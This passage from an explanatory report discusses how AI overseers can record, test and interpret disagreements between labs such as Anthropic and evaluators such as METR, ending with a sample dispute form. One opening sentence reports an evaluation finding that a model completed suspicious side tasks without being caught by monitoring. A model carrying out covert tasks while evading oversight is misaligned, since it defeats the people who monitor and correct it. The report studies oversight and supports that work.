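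Private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic's report described a test in which Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers learned of both changes because METR did not just delete the objection.

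In its review, METR also judged Anthropic's five redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found all five broadly reasonable, though it would have relabelled one and thought part of another passage could be public with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it shared only in correspondence, so readers still cannot check why some objections disappeared.

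### Whether companies respond

Publishing a disagreement achieves little if nobody has to answer it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether companies respond. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

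The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, therefore counted as not having responded. METR's correspondence with Anthropic shows that private exchanges about findings do happen, though a company can answer an objection without fixing the model. If companies had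 quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share they left unaddressed would be 43%.

The study therefore shows that outsiders cannot tell whether companies acted on 86% of serious findings, not that companies ignored them. That is still a problem for an oversight body that has to decide how much to rely on outside testing. The researchers found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy in some way, with binding action in only one case.

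They recommend formal rules for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on those in fields such as transport and finance. A modest version would require a lab to answer each significant finding within, say, 30 days, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing. The lab could send sensitive answers only to the oversight body, which would publish how many it received.

### Signs that someone has suppressed a disagreement

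Pressure on dissenters is hard to prove, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Which way they change their minds is a useful clue. When Anthropic followed up on its staff survey, it contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could hardly have made the result more alarming.

Hanson's result that disagreement is unpredictable suggests a more general test. If an evaluator can predict that it will be less worried after talking to the lab, it should already be less worried. So if private discussions almost always soften an evaluator's objections, either its first drafts are too harsh or it is giving in to pressure. An official can check for this pattern by comparing drafts from before and after the discussions. METR (2026) made this possible for its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research by publishing both versions.

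A lab can also avoid disagreement by choosing evaluators who are unlikely to disagree. It may not need a lenient evaluator if it can choose which report to publish. Suppose a lab can privately consult three independent evaluators, each like the selective evaluator, and publish whichever report is clean. Most high-risk models would get at least one clean report, so a clean report would lower the chance of high risk only from 5% to 4%. If the lab had to publish the first report it received, a clean one would lower the chance to 2.3%. Paying the evaluator adds to the problem, as Stanciuc noted of Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

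The signs to look for are assessments that were started but never published, critical evaluators whose contracts the lab did not renew, and individual staff whom it turned away. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who work in its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate reasons, but an oversight body could ask how many people OpenAI has rejected and on which grounds. It could also require labs to register each outside assessment before it starts, so that there is a record of any that go unpublished.

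Sometimes the parties themselves hide a disagreement behind wording they can all accept. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel could not agree on how much faster ice sheets might slide into the sea, so the range left out that possibility. The summary included a warning about this, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case.

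The same mistake is easy to make in AI assessments. A team split between 0.1% and 10% can unanimously sign a statement that the risk is "low but not negligible". An official can reveal such splits by asking each member for a separate, anonymous number before the team agrees on its wording, and then publishing the range.

### Signs that someone has manufactured a disagreement

A company can gain a lot from a disagreement that isn't real, as the tobacco industry did. From the 1950s, US cigarette makers paid for research and publicity that kept the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled after the evidence had become strong. One of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies could benefit without winning the argument, because as long as it seemed to continue, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and governments had a reason to wait. In 2006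 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

Manufactured doubt works when a decision depends on whether experts disagree. If officials will restrict a model only after all the experts agree that it is dangerous, a lab can block the restriction by finding one expert who disagrees. If officials will hold back any model whose safety is disputed, a competitor or a campaign group can delay a release by disputing it. Officials can remove most of the incentive to manufacture doubt by basing the decision on the strength of each side's evidence.

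Doubters' behaviour is better evidence that a doubt is manufactured than their funding alone, since honest researchers also need funding. Honest doubters can usually name a result that would change their minds, and sometimes they do change their minds. People who manufacture doubt tend to call for more research without ever specifying what it would have to find. The same objections also return after someone has answered them, usually from people who share a funder.

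An oversight body can ask anyone who thinks a risk assessment is too high or too low for a probability and a prediction that can be checked within a year. A sincere dissenter can provide both in an afternoon. If the dissenter is insincere, each failed prediction will make their record look worse. Some honest critics won't be able to offer a forecast, for instance because they object to the logic of an argument. An official can check their reasoning directly without knowing their motives.

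### A form for recording a disagreement

A written record makes it harder to suppress or fake disagreement, provided that the parties fill it in before they negotiate and nobody can delete an entry later. Each party should write its own answers, and the oversight body should add dated corrections without changing the original text. Confidential details can go in a sealed annex, as long as the public page shows that the annex exists.

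The form below covers the dispute over whether Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It contains what an outsider could have known in early December.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, with model and date | Had the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research? |
| Lab's answer and probability | No, though with less confidence than before; no probability published |
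| Evaluator's answer and probability | Plausibly yes; no probability published |
| What both accept | The risk of catastrophe from those models was low |
| Dissent within each party | Not known for this question; METR's team was not unanimous about the pace of research in October |
| Evidence that only one party saw | Anthropic: hands-on use of unreleased models, and how it split its computing power |
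| Evidence withheld from the public | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| How much the objection matters | Decisive for whether the threshold was crossed; does not change the verdict on catastrophe |
| Objections settled in private | Not known |
| Changes of view, with dates and reasons | Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |
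| Lab's response to the objection | The November announcement did not settle the question about July |
| What would settle it | Each party's probability, and the earlier rate of progress that each used for comparison |
| Forecast that each party will be scored on | None yet |
| Decision, and who made it | For the oversight body to complete |
| Next review | When Anthropic first uses a stronger model internally |
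| Confirmed as accurate by each party | Not yet requested |
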